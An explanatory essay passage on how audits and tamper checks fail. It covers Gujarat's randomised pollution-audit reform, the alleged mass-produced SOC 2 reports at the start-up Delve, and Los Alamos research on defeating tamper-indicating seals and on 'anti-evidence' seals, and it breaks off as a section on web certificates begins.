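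A regulator can check old reports for readings clustered just below the limit without visiting any plants. Clustering is a reason to recheck a plant, but it doesn't prove fraud, and an auditor who knows about the test can spread the invented numbers out. (Near-identical reports can be a similar sign of fabricated software-security audits.) Some clustering remained after the reform, with 39% of auditors' particulate readings still falling just below the limit, compared with 14% of the recheckers'.

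### The same auditors under both systems

The new system might have produced better reports simply by attracting better auditors, since it offered good terms and more firms volunteered than it could use. But 9 of the 42 firms in the first year and 15 of the 34 in the second worked under both systems at the same time.

Duflo and colleagues used these firms to separate the effect of the system from differences between auditors. They added "auditor fixed effects" to their statistical model, so the estimate comes only from comparing each firm's reports under one system with its own reports under the other. Readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new system by this estimate, and 15 points less likely without the fixed effects, so there is no sign that a change of auditors explains the improvement.

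The fixed effects also count against the idea that higher fees improved reporting only because audit firms had more money. Extra money could have improved a firm's work at all its plants, but the same firms reported differently depending on who had chosen and paid them and whether anyone might recheck their work. A regulator who tried to fix the old system by separating honest firms from dishonest ones would have had to put some firms in both groups.

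The result is less secure when measured by subtracting the recheckers' readings from the auditors'. By this measure, the new system removed nearly 70% of the under-reporting, but with auditor fixed effects, the estimated improvement was about a quarter smaller and no longer statistically significant (p = 0.12), partly because far fewer readings had a matching recheck.

The blogger gulzar05 (2015) doubted that it took a long and expensive trial to learn that independent auditors do better than those whom the audited firms select and pay. Some Indian states, the blogger noted, already used randomly assigned audits for small public works such as school buildings. The direction of the result was predictable, but its size wasn't. Many of Gujarat's auditors became much more truthful as soon as their incentives changed, although a 1997 article by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein, cited by Duflo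 and colleagues, had held that impartiality was psychologically impossible for auditors deeply involved in their clients' interests. gulzar05 also credits the study with creating the momentum to overcome resistance inside the board.

### Cleaner plants

Plants under the new system polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings spread). J-PAL, the four economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

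The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the reductions came from the worst polluters. The board's penalties probably explain this, since they gave those plants the most to fear from more accurate audits. The board threatened closure or cut off the power in fewer than 10% of cases when its own inspectors found a plant at less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when they found one at more than ten times the limit.

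A few extremely dirty plants in the old-system group account for part of the average effect. Capping the top 1% of readings lowers the effect from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues consider the extreme readings genuine because those plants had histories of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

Around 30% of plants filed no audit report in a given year, and the new system did not significantly change that share. The researchers suspect that some of the dirtiest plants under the old system avoided audits this way. The board could see which reports were missing, and the rules allowed it to close those plants, but a missing report is a useful warning only if the board follows up.

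### Which part made the difference

Every plant in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment can't show how much each part contributed. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and the researchers doubted that some would work alone:

- If auditors earn more but nobody checks their work, they can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant.
- If someone rechecks the readings but plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still brings in business.
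- If the regulator assigns auditors at random but leaves the fee below the cost of the measurements, auditors still can't afford to take them.

Two findings offer clues about the effects of individual parts of the reform. The pollution that new-system auditors reported rose by 0.26 standard deviations, relative to the old system, at the start of the second year, when their pay began to depend on accuracy. This was a before-and-after comparison, so another change at the same time could have caused the rise. There is also tentative evidence that auditors whose work had recently been rechecked reported more accurately at their old-system plants, presumably because they realised that a recheck could happen there too.

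The setting may also have helped. In the year before the study, the board had cut off water or power to about one in ten of the plants, so an honest report of a serious violation could have consequences. Under a regulator who rarely punishes anyone, the same system might improve the data without reducing pollution. Two years may also be too short to reveal new forms of collusion, such as deals between recheckers and auditors. The researchers roughly estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300, though they call these numbers "far from definitive".

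### What Gujarat adopted

The board's leadership approved the reforms in 2012, but the High Court, which had created the audits, had to agree to any change. 3ie dates the new guidelines to 23 January 2015. That March, the board introduced software that assigns auditors to plants at random, so neither its officials nor the auditors can choose the pairings.

Accounts differ on how much of the package survived. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* announced that the guidelines required someone to double-check auditors' work. But 3ie found that only random assignment and set fees were in place in 2019. Board officials read the audit reports, but nobody returned to the plants to repeat the measurements. Officials gave 3ie no reason, but 3ie suggested that the board might lack staff or money, or that existing auditors might have used their influence.

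The omission matters because an official who reads a report can spot a missing page or an odd figure, but not a made-up figure that looks plausible. Without rechecks, the board also can't measure the false-pass rate, so it can't tell whether the reform is still working. The board did continue to assign auditors at random, at least for the 2020–21 audits, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

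The best later evidence comes from *Other important issues*, a chapter of a 2022 report on air pollution in Gujarat by India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG). CAG examined the audit reports of 26 industrial sites for 2017–18 and 2018–19 and found mismatches between the auditors' air readings and those from the board's inspections and from continuous monitors. CAG gave neither the size nor the direction of the mismatches, so they do not show that auditors were again favouring plants, but they are the kind of discrepancy that a recheck would investigate. The audit reports were also not public, so local residents could not compare them with anything. The state government said it would consider publishing them.

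The states of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh consulted on versions of the scheme but kept their rules, under which plants certify themselves. Neither state had Gujarat's court order or its existing body of auditors.

In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued the national Environment Audit Rules, which require random assignment of auditors and bar them from having family or financial ties to the projects they audit. Independence rules for AI auditors have to deal with similar conflicts. The Indian rules leave fees to later guidelines and do not provide for random rechecks. One clause also lists audits that a project's owner assigns, which is hard to reconcile with random assignment. Another makes it misconduct for auditors to disclose confidential information about a project without authorisation.

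There are no results to judge yet. In March 2026, the ministry put the National Productivity Council, a government body, in charge of certifying and registering auditors, according to the council's *About Environment Audit Designated Agency*. In late May, the council was still announcing that application forms would be available soon.

### Credit ratings and reputation

Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that in every audit market they knew of, the audited party hired the auditor. They seem to have missed some exceptions, judging by gulzar05's school buildings, but this arrangement is common. For example, companies and banks that issue bonds usually pay the agencies that give them credit ratings.

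Duflo and colleagues cite two studies from 2011 that point to the same problem in credit ratings. Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business to lose. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within one agency that rated collateralised debt obligations, which are securities backed by pools of debt. The team that monitored ratings after they were issued judged more accurately than the more commercially minded team that awarded them, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. Neither study randomly assigned agencies to issuers, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Gujarat.

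Reforms in finance have mostly left the choice of rating agency or auditor with the client. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to withhold payment over a poor rating, but the issuer can still take its next bond to another agency. Congress considered making companies change their financial auditors periodically. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported the idea, but Congress did not adopt it. Gujarat's experience suggests that rotation would have achieved little by itself if companies could choose the new auditor.

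The effect of reputation on an auditor's honesty depends on who chooses the auditor and what that customer wants. Defenders of the usual arrangement argue that auditors won't risk certifying falsehoods because they need a good reputation. In Gujarat, however, the customers were the plants, and many of them wanted a clean report at a low price. The board wanted the truth, but it did not choose the auditors and had no routine way to find out which ones were lying.

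In a companion study, the same four economists found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more, but auditors under the old system still passed at least 65% of violations. The economists expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large auditors, which have more to lose from a scandal. They note, however, that without regulatory oversight, even very concentrated markets in the United States had failed to keep reporting reliable.

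## The Delve case: 494 near-identical security reports

Gujarat's pollution readings looked suspicious because so many fell just below the legal limit, though any one of them would have looked normal. In March 2026, an anonymous critic used the same kind of evidence against Delve, an American start-up that helps companies obtain security reports. The critic compared several hundred leaked reports and accused the company of mass-producing fakes (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*). Delve denies this.

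### What a SOC 2 report contains

Most of the leaked files were SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) reports. Companies that hold other firms' data, such as cloud providers and payroll processors, show these reports to customers as evidence that they protect the data properly. A certified public accountant must examine the company's controls, which are measures that protect the data, such as cutting off employees' access when they leave. The accountant must also sign the report, and the work follows standards set by the AICPA, the US accountants' professional body. According to Journal of Accountancy's *The risks of quick-turn SOC engagements and what CPAs should know*, SOC 2 is an examination rather than a certification, with the same level of assurance as an audit of a company's accounts.

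A Type I report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, which for Delve's clients was typically three months. If a company has a rule to delete customers' data when they leave, the auditor for a Type I report checks that a sound procedure exists. For Type II, the auditor also picks some customers who left during the period and checks that their data is gone.

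Different parties should write different sections. DeepDelver alleges that at Delve nearly all the text came from one template:

| Section | Who should write it | Who wrote it at Delve, according to DeepDelver |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Auditor's overall conclusion | The auditor | Delve, with an audit firm adding its signature |
| 2. Management's promise that the report is accurate | The company, usually from a template | Delve, with the client adding its signature |
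| 3. Description of the company's systems and security | The company | Delve, apart from a few paragraphs, a network diagram and an organisation chart |
| 4. Controls, tests and results | The company lists the controls; the auditor writes the tests and results | Delve |

The auditor has to be independent of whoever builds the controls, because people who test their own work are likely to miss what they missed when they built it, and they have something to lose by finding a fault. According to DeepDelver's summary of the AICPA's rules, auditors must be independent in fact and in appearance, may not take on management's responsibilities, and must design tests that could catch both deliberate and accidental breaches.

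The conclusion also has to come after the evidence. If somebody writes "no exceptions noted" before seeing any evidence, a company that has the control gets the same result as one that doesn't, so the likelihood ratio of a pass is 1.

### The allegations and Delve's reply

Two MIT dropouts, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, founded Delve in 2023. It joined the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Its selling point was speed. Clients would use its software to gather evidence, which an audit firm would then examine.

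In late December 2025, someone anonymously emailed several hundred Delve clients to say that a company spreadsheet with links to their draft reports had been open to the public. DeepDelver worked for one of those clients and compared notes with people at others. The resulting article accuses Delve of writing the auditors' tests and conclusions for them, and the audit firms of signing without checking. It also accuses Delve of giving clients ready-made evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place.

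DeepDelver admits that the company adopted much of this material. Becoming "compliant" took it about four hours, plus two for each employee, while doing the work properly later took more than 200. When staff worried that they could never pass an audit this way, Delve told them that no client had failed one. That claim should worry anyone relying on the reports, since by DeepDelver's account clients passed without fixing their faults.

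The prices also seem too low to pay for the work, as with Gujarat's cheapest pollution audits. Delve lowered its quote to DeepDelver's company from $15,000 to $6,000. That price covered SOC 2, a second security standard called ISO 27001, and a 200-hour penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system. A director of one of the audit firms later offered DeepDelver audits for both standards for less than $2,000.

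SOC 2 auditors have the same conflict of interest seen in Gujarat, since the companies they examine pay them. A compliance platform can add another if it steers clients towards particular auditors. DeepDelver estimates that over 99% of Delve's clients in the preceding six months used one of two audit firms. If so, an auditor who refused to sign risked losing Delve as a source of hundreds of clients.

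Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims* rejects most of this. It says Delve issues no reports, and that licensed auditors test the controls independently and form their own opinions. Customers can bring their own auditor or choose one from Delve's network. Delve says the auditors supply the report templates, and that its own templates for policies and board minutes are starting points that customers must review and edit. It considers overlap between reports normal because most companies adopt a fixed set of controls based on common standards.

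This is a reasonable explanation for the shared controls and wording, but not for hundreds of companies having the same test results. If the results came from a template the auditors supplied, the auditors would bear more of the blame and Delve less, but a customer reading the report would be no better informed.

The founders later apologised for falling short of their own standards. Kaushik, in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, announced that Delve was removing some audit firms from its network and halting any automation that interacted with audit workflows. He did not say that this automation had written auditors' conclusions. He also blamed the leak on an attacker who had bought Delve's product under false pretences, and called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabrications with data taken out of context. He had told clients in an earlier email, which DeepDelver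 reproduces, that human error made the document public.

DeepDelver's motives matter more for the parts of the story that rest on personal experience than for the file counts, which others can check by repeating the searches on the files DeepDelver posted. In the statement, Kaushik also calls the leaked document "our audit tracking spreadsheet", so its origin does not seem to be in dispute.

### What the leaked files contained

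The leak held 575 text files. DeepDelver identified 81 as ISO 27001 forms and the other 494 as SOC 2 reports, of which 259 were Type II. One awkward sentence, about an "Endpoint Security Solution" that scans devices automatically, appeared in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports.

That figure, the best-known in the case, is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from a search for one sentence, not a comparison of whole reports. The sentence is in Section 3, the company's description of itself, which DeepDelver acknowledges other platforms also help clients write. The repetition shows that the companies used a template, which Delve doesn't deny. It is more serious if the sentence is untrue. DeepDelver's company didn't have the scanning software the sentence describes, and Delve's usual process asked employees only for screenshots of their laptop settings.

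The one report without the sentence was for Duos Edge, a subsidiary of a Nasdaq-listed company, which had replaced the stock description with a detailed one of its own. The report's controls, tests and results were still the same as in the others, so it contained no tests for many of the security measures Duos Edge described. The description also listed five areas as covered by the examination (security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy), but the auditor's tests covered only security.

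In some drafts, the spaces Delve had highlighted in yellow for the client's company description, diagrams and signature were still blank. These drafts already contained the auditor's overall conclusion and the tests, with results wherever the report called for them.

Delve's reply partly fits this, since Delve says customers receive a draft before the auditors test anything. Filling in the expected results early would be bad practice but fairly harmless if auditors then changed every result that their tests contradicted. To see whether they did, DeepDelver compared drafts with final reports that clients had published. For one company, Ziina, the only difference was the audit firm's digital signature. DeepDelver says the same was true of the other companies in the spreadsheet but shows only a few comparisons, so auditors may have corrected some reports.

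Somebody had also tested the system with a nonsense row in the spreadsheet, which gave "g" as the company's name, legal name and website. The draft generated from it included an "Independent Service Auditor's Report". This resembles Energy Star's approval of a petrol-powered alarm clock, except that there is no sign that an auditor ever signed the draft. It suggests that the software produced auditors' text without any evidence, but not that an audit firm would have approved the company.

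Delve also hosted "trust pages", public web pages where clients list their security measures. DeepDelver checked 322 pages that covered SOC 2 alone, and 321 listed the same 51 controls. Clients that had all put the same controls in place would have matching lists, but DeepDelver's company could publish its page, with every control shown as complete, before it had done any work. The list did not change afterwards, and it included a penetration test that never happened. If other clients' pages worked the same way, as DeepDelver says they did, their false-pass rate was 100%.

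### "Could not be tested"

The most telling pattern is in the Type II reports. Some controls operate only when something happens, such as a security incident. If there hasn't been one, auditors usually note no exceptions and add that the control could not be tested. This is honest and useful because it shows readers which controls remain untested.

All 259 Type II reports listed the same four controls as untestable:

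| Control | Reason for not testing it |
|---|---|
| Responding to security incidents and recording their causes | No security incidents |
| Telling staff about significant changes to key roles | No significant changes |
| Holding cybersecurity insurance | No cyber incidents |
| Deleting customers' data when they leave | No customers left |

The insurance entry makes no sense even in a single report, because an auditor can read an insurance policy whether or not anyone has made a claim. DeepDelver's company had no policy. The other three entries are plausible for any one company, and a customer who received only one report would have had no reason to object to them.

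They stop being plausible when every company has them. Suppose that each company independently had a 5% chance of a security incident during its three months. The chance that none of the 259 had one is 0.95²⁵⁹, or about 2 in a million. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate and on how many reports someone compares:

| Chance of the event at each company | No event in 1 report | In 5 reports | In 20 reports | In 259 reports |
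|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 95% | 82% | 7% |
| 5% | 95% | 77% | 36% | about 2 in a million |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 1% | less than 1 in a trillion trillion |

If only 1% of companies had incidents, a clean record across all 259 would be unusual but not astonishing, and DeepDelver concedes that there may have been no breaches. The entries about staff and customers are harder to defend. Start-ups often reorganise and lose customers, so 20% in three months is not a high estimate for either. For all 259 reports to be true, every company must have kept its key people in the same roles, lost no customers and avoided incidents.

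The calculation assumes that the companies' outcomes were independent. Companies that share a supplier might have quiet periods together, which would make a clean record across all of them more likely. Differences in risk between companies would make it less likely. If the average chance is 5% but some companies run a higher risk than others, the probability that all of them have a clean record is lower than 2 in a million.

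The calculation makes it very unlikely that auditors examined 259 companies and happened to find the same thing each time. It can't be used to distinguish fraud from placeholder text that the auditors meant to replace; comparing drafts with final reports gives better evidence on that question. The repeated wording isn't damning in itself, even though the incident entry is missing the same verb in all 259 reports. An auditor may reasonably paste in a stock sentence whenever it is true, but the problem is that this one appeared in every report.

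### Why customers could not see the pattern

In each report, the false entry (if it was false) looked exactly like a true one, which makes it a silent failure. It became visible only when someone could compare a large share of the issuer's output, and SOC 2 reports are confidential. A hospital that buys software from one Delve client normally sees one report. Delve and the audit firms could see hundreds, but they had the least reason to raise the alarm. Outsiders got the chance only because of a leak. (Web certificates have public logs that make such comparisons routine.)

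Customers who asked for the evidence behind a report did better. DeepDelver says that many large companies ticked a box and never looked at the report. Stricter ones asked questions that DeepDelver's company could not answer honestly, and it lost several deals. For instance, a customer who asks for the penetration test report can discover that no test took place without seeing other companies' files. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), from the security advisory firm IANS, recommends that businesses pick five to ten controls at random from their own trust pages and check that current evidence exists for them.

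Asking for evidence works less well if the evidence is also ready-made. Lovable, one of Delve's best-known clients, had a report from another audit firm, Prescient, and the report's tests and conclusions seemed specific to Lovable. But DeepDelver found Delve's stock board minutes in the report's supporting material, and suspects that Delve misled Prescient. A conscientious auditor who has not seen the same minutes at other companies can easily take them for normal.

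### What happened next

Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve clients Lovable, Wispr Flow and 11x announced moves to rival platforms. Scape, another client, assured its customers in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed and operated independently of Delve. That may well be true, but a company without the controls would say the same. Delve offered its customers free penetration tests and free re-audits by independent firms, which could settle the matter for individual companies. A public count of how many passed would be more informative, because it would give a first estimate of how often the original reports were wrong.

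Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed that it had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down (Hills, *$300M Startup Delve Dropped by Y Combinator After Compliance Scandal Claims*). Kocalar described the split as "parting ways". The allegations were still unproven on 21 May, when Chio (2026), who heads a company that sells vendor-risk software, published an opinion article about them, *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*. Neither Chio nor The Tech mentions criminal charges or an official investigation.

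Mondaq's legal commentary *The Delve Scandal* suggests that such reports are not the norm but says there is no way to tell. In February 2026, before the scandal, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of fast and easy threaten SOC credibility* quoted practitioners who feared that software vendors' emphasis on speed was pressuring audit firms to cut corners.

In May, the AICPA sent an alert to its peer reviewers, the accountants who inspect other accounting firms' work. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes the same problem as the Delve case, though it doesn't mention Delve. Some firms rely too heavily on outside platforms and produce identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. According to the alert, reading a single SOC 2 file is often not enough, and reviewers should ask how a firm uses such platforms, whether its timelines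 are realistic, and whether it adapts its work to each client. If the risk looks high, they may select several examinations, often about five, from different partners and compare the reports with one another and with the previous year's.

If a firm has not done the work properly, the reviewer will probably class its examinations as "nonconforming". The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work. AICPA staff also planned, from 1 June, to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early and help them choose which files to inspect.

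Five reports are too few to expose a false "no incidents" entry on its own. At a 5% incident rate, five honest reports would all contain that entry 77% of the time. Five reports should be enough to expose wholesale copying, because companies of different sizes would rarely call for the same risk assessment and sample sizes. But each peer review covers only one audit firm. If a platform gives the same board minutes to clients of several auditors, as DeepDelver alleges, a reviewer may see only one copy.

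The AICPA has since proposed updating the criteria that SOC 2 auditors apply. Its *Audit & Assurance* dates the proposal 28 October 2026, ten days after an announcement that the AICPA was moving into assurance for AI.

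## Physical tamper seals: recording a break versus losing a proof

A false SOC 2 report looks just like a true one. People have used physical seals to avoid this problem for at least 7,000 years. An intact plastic strap on a shipping container, or intact foil under a medicine bottle's cap, is meant to show that nobody has opened it since it was sealed, because opening it should leave a mark.

Roger Johnston, a physicist, led a team at Los Alamos National Laboratory that looked for weaknesses in security devices. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006) contrasts seals with locks, which delay an intruder, and burglar alarms, which report an intruder immediately. A seal only records the entry for someone to find later. It suits goods that are too cheap to lock up or too far away for guards to reach. Johnston objects to the phrase "tamper-proof seal" because a seal can show tampering only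 if it can be tampered with.

### What the inspector has to know

Anyone can see that a seal is torn or missing. It is much harder to recognise one that somebody has opened and reclosed, or replaced with a copy. To do that, an inspector needs to know what an untouched seal of that type looks like and which serial number it should have, but according to Johnston, most inspectors have no genuine sample for comparison. Johnston and Warner, who continued the work at Argonne National Laboratory, say a related mistake in election security is to assume that a seal is either blatantly ripped open or untouched.

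*Security Printing and Seals*, a textbook chapter by Ross Anderson, describes a test that Johnston's team gave to about 70 tamper-detection experts at a conference on seals in March 2006. The team had used simple methods to tamper with nine of 30 food and drug products, and asked each expert to pick the three out of ten that looked tampered with. The experts did no better than chance, although most took longer than the four seconds per product that the instructions allowed. They were therefore about as likely to call a product "untouched" when it had been tampered with as when it hadn't (a likelihood ratio of about 1).

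Inspectors can also be too suspicious. The team made counterfeit impressions of clay seals like those of the ancient Near East and mixed them with genuine ones. Volunteers misjudged nearly a third of the impressions and tended to call too many fake, even though they knew that fakes were a small minority.

### All 94 seals, then all 244

Johnston and colleagues counted a seal as defeated if someone could open it and reseal the container, with the same seal or a counterfeit, without being detected by the usual inspection. Tearing a seal off did not count. Johnston and Garcia (1996), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, reported that all 94 seals they studied could be defeated. Johnston, Warner and colleagues (2006), in *New Tamper-Indicating Seals*, reported the same result for 244 seals.

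| | 1996 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Seals defeated | 94 of 94 | 244 of 244 |
| Attacks devised | 132 | 393 |
| Time needed | 4.3 minutes on average, across all attacks | 1.4 minutes on average, median 43 seconds, for the fastest attack on each seal |
| Cost of tools and supplies | $56 on average | $78 on average, median $5, for the fastest attack on each seal |
| Correlation between a seal's price and the time needed | 0.08 | 0.10 |
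| Extra time for each extra dollar of price | less than 1 second | 0.3 seconds |

The fall in the average time doesn't mean that seals got worse, because the later figure covers only the fastest attack on each seal. Both figures are for practised attackers. In the later study, devising an attack took a median of 12 minutes, though learning to carry it out well often took much longer.

Half of the 244 seals were used for critical, high-security purposes, and 46 were used somewhere for nuclear safeguards, the checks that nuclear material has not gone missing. The most expensive seal cost about 10,000 times as much as the cheapest, but price accounted for only about 1% of the variation in how long a seal took to defeat (a correlation of 0.10). Electronic seals did not do much better than mechanical ones. Johnston says this is partly because inspectors trust the electronic reader even when they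 can see damage on the seal.

The evidence that inspectors would have missed these attacks is uneven. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Anti-Evidence Seals* (2006) reports that the team confirmed 7% of the 393 attacks in rigorous blind tests with the seals' actual users or inspectors, and another 7% in informal tests. For 52%, users watched a demonstration or heard a briefing and agreed that the attack would work. For the remaining 34%, no user was available and the team relied on its own judgement. So "all 244" means experts found at least one convincing attack on each seal. It is not a false-pass rate like the one from the covert airport tests.

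The 100% figure is also less informative than it looks. Johnston (2005), in *Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals*, argues that every seal has vulnerabilities, so an assessment that finds none is worthless and should be repeated. On that view, every competent assessment will find a way to defeat the seal, so a defeat alone can't distinguish a good seal from a bad one. The time, money and skill needed to defeat the seal can distinguish them, which is why Johnston compares an assessment to an IQ test, which nobody passes or fails.

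Some managers who saw the results wondered whether to use seals at all. Johnston thinks giving them up would be a mistake, because about 60% of the attacks had simple, cheap countermeasures, mostly changes in how people install and inspect the seals. A modest seal used carefully can work better than a sophisticated one used badly. But *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* (Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco, 2002) found that users almost never made such changes.

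### Seals on New Jersey's voting machines

New Jersey sealed its voting machines but paid little attention to inspecting the seals. Poll workers were supposed to write down the serial number of the seal on each vote cartridge so that officials could spot a substitute. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, 2004-2008*, a post by the computer scientist Andrew Appel, describes dozens of precinct reports, obtained by a colleague through an open-records request, in which workers had forgotten to record the number about half the time. Counties also tended to reuse serial numbers. When Appel examined the machines in 2008 as an expert witness in a lawsuit, he found that the cover over the vote-counting software had a place for a seal but no seal.

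When the judge asked how New Jersey would protect the voting machines, the state added more seals. Princeton CITP's *Seals on NJ voting machines, October-December 2008* lists three pieces of tape, a wire seal and a screw cap, all from categories that Johnston and Garcia had described as easy to defeat. *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Schneier, 2011) quotes Appel's later conclusion that the state's procedures had been "not at all effective".

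Better seals would not have settled who should inspect them. In Princeton CITP's *Why seals can't secure elections* (2011), Appel points out that voters and losing candidates need the assurance, while the officials who choose and train the inspectors may have a stake in the result. In the 1890s, witnesses from every party looked into the empty ballot box in the morning and stayed near it until the count, so nobody had to trust any one official. A seal replaces those witnesses while the box is out of sight. It can do so properly only if the parties' own witnesses are trained on that particular seal, and Appel knew of no election that had tried this.

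### Storing the proof instead of the alarm

Johnston's team thought ordinary seals had a basic design flaw. An ordinary seal must produce a sign when somebody opens it, then preserve that sign until an inspector arrives, perhaps weeks later. In the meantime, the intruder may be able to hide or erase the sign, or fit a fresh seal. An inspector who finds no sign can't tell whether nobody opened the container or an intruder concealed the break-in.

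The team's alternative, the "anti-evidence" seal, contains a secret from the start and destroys it when somebody opens the container. The inspector checks for the secret and treats a missing or wrong answer as a sign of tampering. An intruder has no alarm to erase and would have to supply the destroyed secret, so even a perfect copy of the hardware isn't enough.

One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and works like this:

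1. The user switches it on and presses a button. The seal picks a random key between 1 and 65,535, based on the exact microsecond of the press, and displays it. The user writes it down.
2. The user puts the seal in the container and closes it before a countdown ends. The display goes blank, and a sensor starts watching for light.
3. Each minute, the seal combines the key with the time to calculate a two-letter code. It uses a hash function, a calculation that is easy to do but hard to reverse.
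4. When anyone opens the container, the seal erases the key within microseconds. Its display then permanently shows the time of opening and the code for that minute.
5. The inspector opens the container in the normal way and checks that the displayed time is the current time. A computer program with the original key checks that the code is right for that time.

The seal reacts the same way to an intruder and an inspector, but the intruder has to open the container before the inspector does. Johnston illustrates this with a toy formula that divides the key by the time, drops the fraction, subtracts 26 until the result is no more than 26, and converts that number to a letter. With a key of 97,216, opening the container at 10:30 gives 97,216 ÷ 1,030, or 94 without the fraction, which reduces to 16, the letter P. An inspector who opens it at 14:00 should see Q. An intruder who opens it at 10:30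 sees only P, and the key needed to calculate Q is then gone.

The real seal uses 13 possible letters in each of two positions, so there are 169 codes and a guess has a 0.6% chance of being right. Seeing one code doesn't reveal the key, because roughly 400 keys produce the same code at any given time.

If guessing were the only way to get past the seal and untouched containers always passed, a pass would have a likelihood ratio of 169. But the seal also has to detect the opening. If its sensor missed one opening in 20, the false-pass rate would rise to about 5.6% and the likelihood ratio would fall to 18. Raising the ratio would then require a better sensor, because longer codes would barely change it.

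The Time Trap can also expose inspectors who skip inspections. If headquarters keeps the key, the inspector has to report the time and code from the display, and can't work out the code without opening the container. An inspector who stayed in the office would have to guess the code, whereas Gujarat's pollution auditors could make up plausible readings. Johnston's team calls this "anti-gundecking", after an old naval term for shirking. Anderson also sees it as a way to check that port staff have looked at each of thousands of containers.

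### Making the proof perish

The general principle is to make the proof of a claim perish when the claim becomes false. Someone who relies on an ordinary seal takes the absence of bad news as good news, so anything that suppresses the bad news produces a silent failure. With a perishable proof, silence counts against the claim. (Website certificates that lapse unless somebody renews them do something similar with the passage of time.)

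The principle works only if whatever makes the claim false also destroys the proof. The Time Trap's key disappears when its sensor detects an opening, so a correct code is good evidence that nobody has opened the container since the countdown. The recipient can't tell from the code whether the goods were safe when they were packed.

A perishable proof also produces false alarms, because it can perish by accident. The Time Trap erases its key if the battery runs low, since an intruder might have tampered with the battery. Johnston and colleagues say no electronic seal can reliably distinguish a battery that ran down on its own from one that was tampered with. Suppose intruders open 100 of 100,000 containers, and the seals on 1% of the others fail by accident. Even if the seals detect every intrusion, they also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 11 is real. Staff who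 keep finding accidental failures may investigate later alarms less carefully.

Innocent breakages also give guilty people an excuse. Anderson's example is the seal on a lorry's speed limiter, which often breaks when somebody steam-cleans the engine. The police therefore can't prosecute a driver on a broken seal alone, and drivers know it. Putting the seal inside the container, as with the Time Trap, makes accidental damage a less plausible excuse.

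Someone might also break seals deliberately to raise the alarm. In a post on Freedom to Tinker, Appel considers a vandal who openly cuts every seal in an election. In principle, officials should throw out the votes those seals protected, but repeat elections are rare and messy. Appel suspects that officials usually would not even notice the cut seals. A seal that fails visibly is therefore of little use unless people have decided beforehand how to respond.

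Another drawback is that the key must stay secret, because anyone who has it can calculate the right code for any time. The Time Trap therefore protects against outsiders but not against a dishonest person who set it or a headquarters that wants a clean result. In an election, the officials would hold the keys, so Appel's question about who inspects applies again. The key only has to stay secret for one shipment, though, and inspectors can report the codes over an open telephone line. Some of the other prototypes are more demanding, because they release their secret only to someone with a password, which the sender must get safely to the destination.

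Finally, someone has to check the seal. If its key was erased in a warehouse last month, nobody knows until an inspector looks at the display and checks the code. With the Time Trap, headquarters can detect a skipped inspection, but only if someone there notices that a code is missing.

### Few signs of adoption

A few existing seals, including a fibre-optic one for nuclear material, already relied on a complex pattern that tampering should disrupt. Johnston's team thought such patterns were often easier to copy than people assumed, and preferred to store a secret instead.

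By 2006 the team had devised more than 20 new seals, many based at least partly on anti-evidence, but said it had the money to take only four beyond proof of principle. The parts for a Time Trap cost $8, and the team guessed that mass production could cut this to $3, while the cheapest mechanical seals cost four cents. Johnston and colleagues rated the security of their prototypes from medium to high but called these ratings "only speculation", because none of the seals was fully developed. The team had defeated every other seal it studied, so the new ones needed the same testing before anyone relied on them.

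The team found very little interest in better seals in Washington, and said there had been more before the September 2001 attacks. In the 2020 edition of the textbook, Anderson describes the anti-evidence approach favourably but gives no example of its use at scale. He also says that most seals on the market are still fairly easy to defeat, and that many ideas in the field have come and gone without much effect. He doubts that new technology will help while markets are broken and people ignore how the whole system works. In his account, tamper-evident packaging mainly serves to reassure the customer.

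## Website certificates and warrant canaries: expiry, withdrawal and public logs

A web browser checks a site's certificate every time it opens a secure connection, and blocks the page if the certificate fails. Visible failures rarely go unnoticed because software does the checking, whereas a tamper seal works only if an inspector remembers to look at it.

Software can do the checking because a web certificate makes only a narrow claim, that a particular cryptographic key belongs to whoever controls a particular domain, such as example.com. The certificate is not evidence that the site's owner is honest. A fraudster who registers examp1e.com controls that domain and can get a genuine certificate for it.

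### What the browser checks

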